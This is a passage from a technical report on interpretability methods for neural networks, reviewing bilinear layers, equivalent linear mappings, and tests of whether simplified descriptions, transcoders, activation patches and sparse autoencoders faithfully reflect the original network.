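Pearce and colleagues compared bilinear and SwiGLU layers in a small model trained on stories. They also converted TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters, to bilinear layers. TinyLlama's activation function is z × sigmoid(βz), with β = 1. They gradually lowered β to 0, where the sigmoid is always ½ and the function is linear.

| Comparison | Loss, bilinear | Loss, SwiGLU |
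|---|---|---|
| Small model, same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.321 |
| Small model, same training time | 1.337 | 1.336 |
| TinyLlama after 400 million more tokens | 2.217 | 2.168 |

The penalty for converting a model is small, but the converted model is a different network, so an explanation of it might not apply to the original. These language models keep normalisation and softmax attention, so the exact formula covers only one MLP layer at a time. Stacking layers makes the formula much more complicated, because two bilinear layers can multiply four inputs together and ten can multiply 1,024.

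*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) also replaces the softmax. Its attention weights are the product of two query-key scores, so they no longer have to add up to a fixed total. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, 500-million-parameter language models of this kind needed about 4% more batches of data to match the loss of ordinary ones. Given the experiment's limitations, the post estimates the true difference to be between 15% worse and 10% better.

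The complete table for a deep network of this kind is too large to write out, but Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues can compare two such networks layer by layer, without any data. Their similarity score is 1 exactly when one network's output is always a positive multiple of the other's. In one test, they trained an image classifier to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared in the corner. Their score detected the change, while comparisons based on ordinary images missed it. A score of 1 covers every possible input, which no finite test can do, but the two networks may still use different internal steps.

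*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) leaves the original network unchanged and calculates the quadratic function closest to it, assuming normally distributed inputs. For MLPs trained on handwritten digits, the quadratic explained over 95% of the variance in the output. But a quadratic that fits perfectly on familiar inputs can fail on others. If x₁ and x₂ are the contributions of "New" and "York", the quadratic 0.5x₁x₂ matches the neuron whenever each is 0 or 1. If "New" contributed 2 and "York" contributed 0, the neuron would output 0.5 and the quadratic would output 0.

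Few researchers have worked on this. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) lists only three substantive works that use tensors for interpretability, including the one on bilinear MLPs.

### A linear equivalent for one input

The other approach keeps an ordinary language model and describes it on one input at a time. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, writes each nonlinear step as A(x)x, a matrix that depends on the input multiplied by the input itself. Running the model on a particular text x* gives a value for every A(x*), and Golden then holds these values fixed:

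- normalisation becomes division by a constant;
- each gate in an MLP becomes a fixed multiplier;
- the softmax becomes a fixed set of attention weights.

Everything that remains is linear, provided the model has no bias terms, as is true of many open models. The whole calculation then reduces to one matrix for each input token:

y* = J₀x*₀ + J₁x*₁ + … + Jₖx*ₖ

Here y* is the final vector from which the model predicts the next token. For Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, the reconstruction had a relative error below 10⁻¹³, close to the limit of the computer's numerical precision. An earlier version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), applied the method to a compressed Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

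The equation holds only at x* because it freezes values that change with the input. For example, the SiLU function is z × sigmoid(z). At z = 2 the sigmoid is 0.881, so freezing it there gives 0.881z.

| Input | SiLU | Frozen at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.762 |
| 2.1 | 1.871 | 1.850 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| −2 | −0.238 | −1.762 |

The frozen function is exact at 2, but it doesn't predict small changes from there correctly. Moving from 2 to 2.1 raises the SiLU by 0.109 and the frozen version by only 0.088. The ordinary derivative at 2 is 1.09, which predicts the small change well, but multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18 instead of the SiLU's actual output, 1.762. One has to choose between a linear map that reproduces the output and one that predicts how the output changes nearby.

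Golden notes that the matrices differ for every text and change greatly even a short distance from x*. Golden considers this less serious for language models, because their inputs are always tokens from a fixed vocabulary, never the points in between. But explanations usually involve comparing one text with another. Replacing "princess" with "prince" gives a new input with its own matrices, and the old ones can't predict the result.

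An exact match at one input is weak evidence by itself. For any single input x* with output y*, the matrix y*x*ᵀ/‖x*‖² also gives the right output, and it can be built without knowing the model's weights. Golden's matrices are more informative because they combine the model's weights with its gates and attention.

However, freezing those values hides the reasons for them. On the string BCQ from the skip-trigram dispute, the first head attends to B and writes nothing, while the second attends to C and promotes F. In the linear equivalent, the answer would therefore come entirely from C, even though the same C leads to T when it follows A. The first letter affects the answer only through the attention weights, which the linear equivalent holds fixed.

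Golden applied SVD to the matrices to interpret them. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The read directions matched words such as "bridge" and "Marin", and the write directions matched possible next words such as "most" and "first". In earlier layers, the directions didn't match recognisable words. The matrices were close to rank one, which Golden takes as evidence that language models work in very few dimensions. But each matrix describes a single prediction, and different texts can use different directions.

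The calculation is practical only for short texts. It took about 10 seconds for eight tokens in Llama 3.2 3B. For longer inputs, a faster method finds only the strongest directions. *TensorLens* (2026) represents a whole transformer in a similar way, with a table that connects every coordinate at every input position to every coordinate at every output position. For 1,000 tokens and 3,072 dimensions, the full table would have more than nine trillion entries, and the paper lists high memory use as a limitation.

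Golden also computed the matrices for an intermediate layer on "The Golden Gate", applied them to a different prompt and mixed the result into that layer's output. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden regards these pilot results as confirmation that the matrices capture meaning. A simpler explanation is that a matrix close to rank one outputs nearly the same direction for any input. The experiment therefore shows that this direction promotes "bridge", but not that the matrix describes how the model processes the new prompt.

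## Tests of whether a conclusion holds in the original network

Golden's linear maps reproduce a model's output almost perfectly on one text but can fail on another. The other descriptions in this report can fail in similar ways, so researchers need to check whether the conclusions they draw from a description also hold in the original network.

### New inputs

The simplest check is to compare the description with the network on inputs unlike those used to build it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers to close brackets in strings with 20 bracket types, nested up to ten deep. The second layer's attention has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. They collected that layer's queries and keys on 1,000 training strings, applied SVD to these activations rather than to the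 weights, and kept only the strongest directions.

With just four directions, the simplified model made nearly all the same predictions as the original on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On strings with unfamiliar patterns, the original got almost everything right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Replacing each query and key with the nearest cluster centre produced a similar gap. When brackets were nested more deeply than in training, the original was about 75% accurate. A simplified model with eight directions did poorly on some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled well.

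The strongest directions captured coarse properties, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. These properties are often enough to find the right bracket in a familiar string, but the original network also relied on finer distinctions that account for little of the variance.

Another simplification, which required no data, put all the attention on the highest-scoring token. It matched the original network except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. It still failed the test, because anyone relying on it would overestimate the original network's accuracy on such inputs.

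Friedman and colleagues also found the gap in four-layer models trained on Java and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. When they simplified one head, apparently an induction head, the model kept 75% of its correct predictions of repeated words in Java but as few as 61% in the other languages. They found no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to the next bracket.

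A description that fails this test may still be accurate for the inputs used to build it. Using more varied inputs can help, but the description may still omit a feature that accounts for little variance.

### Right outputs by the wrong steps

New inputs expose a wrong mechanism only if someone happens to choose inputs on which it gives the wrong answer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, instead used a network whose mechanism is known. It computes the absolute value of each input with two neurons:

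|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained to imitate this network normally learned the same two features for each input. Olah then made one example, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder then learned a feature that recognises p and writes p, although the network treats p like any other input. This special feature reduces the sparsity penalty because p activates it alone instead of three of the network's own features.

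The transcoder's features for the first three inputs also changed, so they no longer activated on p. Suppose, for example, that the special feature is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and the feature for positive x₁ becomes ReLU(x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃), with matching changes for x₂ and x₃. The transcoder still matches the network on p and on (1, 0, 0, …). But on (1, 1, 0, …) it outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0, …), while the network returns the input unchanged.

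Language models probably memorise some of the text that is repeated in their training data. A transcoder feature for a repeated passage could therefore reflect memorisation by either the model or the transcoder, and the feature alone doesn't show which.

Olah's partial remedy uses the Jacobian J, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. On p, each of the network's outputs depends only on its own input, but the special feature makes each of the first three depend on all three. Olah added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians, estimated with random vectors v to avoid computing the full tables:

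the average of ‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖²

This removed the special feature, although some of the other features remained slightly wrong. Olah calls the work very preliminary and doesn't recommend matching the Jacobian exactly for networks with superposition. This is because if a feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other things, the Jacobian includes small effects on those other things, which a good description should leave out.

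An ordinary transcoder has to match the network after every layer, which limits how much its steps can differ from the network's. Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom because their features can write directly to later layers. In a 2026 follow-up, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, researchers trained them on a logical task with a known solution. The transcoders could replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations, which matched the network's behaviour but hid the intermediate steps.

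Nobody knows the right steps in a real model, but one can still test a replacement by running it under different conditions. The transcoders that Bushnaq and colleagues trained on their model's final output did badly when the errors in their inputs changed. Training each transcoder separately prevents it from learning to correct the others' errors, but then the errors add up. Replacing one MLP layer with a separately trained transcoder raised the loss by 0.13–0.19 nats, while replacing all four raised it by 0.56–0.99 nats.

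A transcoder that fails these tests may still show what information a layer contains, but not how the layer computes its output.

### Interventions that create a new pathway

Changing the network itself looks like stronger evidence than imitating it. In activation patching, researchers run a network on one input but replace some of its activations with those from another. If h and h′ are the activations on the two inputs, patching along a unit-length direction v gives

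h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

which changes only the part of h that lies along v. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can work along a direction the network doesn't use. Their smallest example copies a number x through three hidden units:

hidden = (x, 0, x)

output = 2 × second unit + third unit

The first unit does not affect the output. The second could affect it, but that unit is always zero. This table shows the result of patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1.

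| Patch | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch works as well as patching the third unit, which carries the number. It combines a unit that differs between the inputs with a unit that can affect the output. This activates a pathway that normally does nothing.

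In each MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, the output matrix turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to find directions that seemed to carry the order of the two names in indirect object identification. They then removed the part of each direction that can't affect the relevant later steps, which for the residual stream were three heads known to copy the name.

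| Patch | Loss of preference for the right name | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A loss above 100% means that, on average, the patch made the model score the wrong name above the right one. The residual-stream direction works for the expected reason, but most of the MLP direction's effect depends on a component that the rest of the network doesn't use. Makelov and colleagues found a more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Random weights can't contain a learned mechanism for names, so a successful patch in an MLP layer is weak evidence of one.

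The same problem affects edits to weights. Removing the part of an activation x along v, where v can now have any length, has the same effect as a rank-one edit to the layer's output matrix:

W_out(x − (v·x)v) = (W_out − (W_out v)vᵀ)x

ROME, a method for changing facts in a language model, also makes rank-one edits to this matrix. Makelov and colleagues used interventions of this form to closely approximate ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL. Removing the unread part of v almost completely destroyed the effect. A rank-one piece can therefore make a model give a new answer without replacing a stored one. The hand edit to VPD's emoticon piece is less open to this objection, because nobody searched for a read direction that would make it work.

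### The reply on illusions

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that the test also rejects the third unit in the small example, even though that unit is clearly the right answer. Removing the unread part of the direction (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains.

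That result depends on leaving the vector short. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it to length one. They expect this to increase the loss, but it restores the full output of 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because both directions reduce to a multiple of (0, 2, 1). The rescaled test therefore can't distinguish the right direction from the misleading one in this network, which has only one output. The test can use more outputs in GPT-2, where the layer writes to 768 dimensions.

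Wu and colleagues also consider that a search with a 4.2% success rate has found nothing, and point out that the preference measure can fall by half without changing the prediction. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of a model often share a signal, so three parts with effects this large could together change the prediction. Wu and colleagues' own search had success rates of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. The two groups agree on these measurements but disagree about whether to call the MLP direction an illusion or a fact about the geometry of the activations. On either view, the patch does not show that the layer normally supplies the names' order.

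### Where a fact is stored and where it can be changed

ROME edits a fact in a layer chosen by causal tracing. This test first adds noise to the words that name the subject, so that the model no longer gives the right answer. For example, noise on "Space Needle" reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The test then restores the original activations in a few layers at a time. If the answer returns, those layers are taken to contain the fact.

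In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and tried to change each fact at several layers. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing located there, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

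ROME's edits at layer 6 achieved 99% of the possible improvement on average, so there was little variation in their success for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, models and measures of success. Tracing was somewhat more informative when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite the noise, though even then the choice of layer mattered much more.

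Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, went further by searching for the best edit at each location. They started with 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, chosen because simple classifiers could use the heads' activations to tell true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to these heads made the model more truthful, while doing the same to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looked like good evidence that the chosen heads were special.

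Wang and Veitch then trained rank-one weight changes, restricted to the same heads. Training the chosen heads now worked about as well as training all the heads, but so did training many of the random sets. Of 24 random heads tested one at a time, five were enough on their own, and none of the five had looked promising in the classifier results. The chosen heads kept only a small advantage on multiple-choice questions.

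A successful edit therefore shows that a place in the network can control a behaviour, but the network may not normally use that place for it. The evidence that it does is stronger if well-trained edits elsewhere fail, or if removing what is already at that place damages the behaviour. Removal can also mislead, as the pair of cancelling pieces in the three-feature network showed.

### Random networks and random directions

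A score means little if a network that has learned nothing gets the same one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of them with random weights. One version replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. Another did the same but kept the trained embeddings, and a third used the weights from before training.

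A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens activated the feature. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores for random and trained networks were similar. Scores fell to about chance in a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred. The test can therefore detect when structure is absent, but much of the structure it detects may come from the text rather than from what the network learned.

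A simple measure of how many different tokens activate a feature did separate trained networks from random ones. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens than features in earlier layers, whereas in random networks they mostly still responded to one or a few. The autoencoders probably found real structure in the random networks, but it was close to the identity of the input token.

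In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language models intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. They fixed each feature's write direction at a random value in one version, and its read direction in another. A looser version let each write direction move during training, but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

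| Measure | Random baselines | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted changes to the model's answers | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The looser version is less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 with a random direction can have a learned part 0.6 times its total length. But full training has such a small advantage that these scores can't show that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

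Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth type recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all the features were equally common, so it is possible to recover the features.

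If a random baseline scores as well as the method, the score is not evidence that the features are genuine, though they may be. The same is true of intruder-detection scores for weight pieces.

### Repeating the decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD five times on the same model to test whether its pieces depend on the random numbers it starts from. They looked for each piece's closest match in another run and averaged the cosine similarities of these matches. They did the same for transcoders.

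| Pieces or features | Average best match |
|---|---|
| VPD write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD pieces, both directions together | 0.28 |
| VPD components, after grouping | 0.32 |
| Transcoders trained on each layer's activations | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on each layer's activations | 0.61 |
| Transcoders trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.35 |

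Before training, the best matches for VPD averaged about 0.13 for single directions and 0.01 for whole pieces, so the runs agree far more than chance would predict. The figure for whole pieces is lower partly because the cosine similarity of two rank-one pieces is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions. If two pieces' read directions match at 0.7 and their write directions also match at 0.7, the pieces match at only 0.49 overall.

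These averages are still low for a method meant to find a network's mechanisms. They are also ambiguous, since an average of 0.5 could mean that every piece has a mediocre match, or that nearly half the pieces return almost exactly and the rest have no match better than chance. In the second case, researchers could put more trust in the pieces that return.

The training target seems to matter a lot. Transcoders agree much better when they are trained to reproduce each layer's activations, which rules out many alternatives that matching only the final output would allow. Bushnaq and colleagues deliberately constrain the hidden activations less in VPD, because they don't want it to reproduce noise from superposition.

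They are unsure how much weight to give these results. A network may have many equally good decompositions, in which case two runs could differ and both be mechanistically faithful. Agreement between runs doesn't prove faithfulness either. SVD gives the same pieces every time if the singular values are distinct, whether or not those pieces match the directions the network uses. Every transcoder trained on Olah's repeated example could also learn the same false feature.

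Checking whether different runs support the same conclusion is therefore more useful than comparing their pieces. Two VPD runs might divide a query matrix differently and still both show that one piece directs several heads to recent tokens. Disagreement about behaviour is more serious. Drori's pruned circuits disagreed about pronouns on new sentences, so they can't all have described what the model does.
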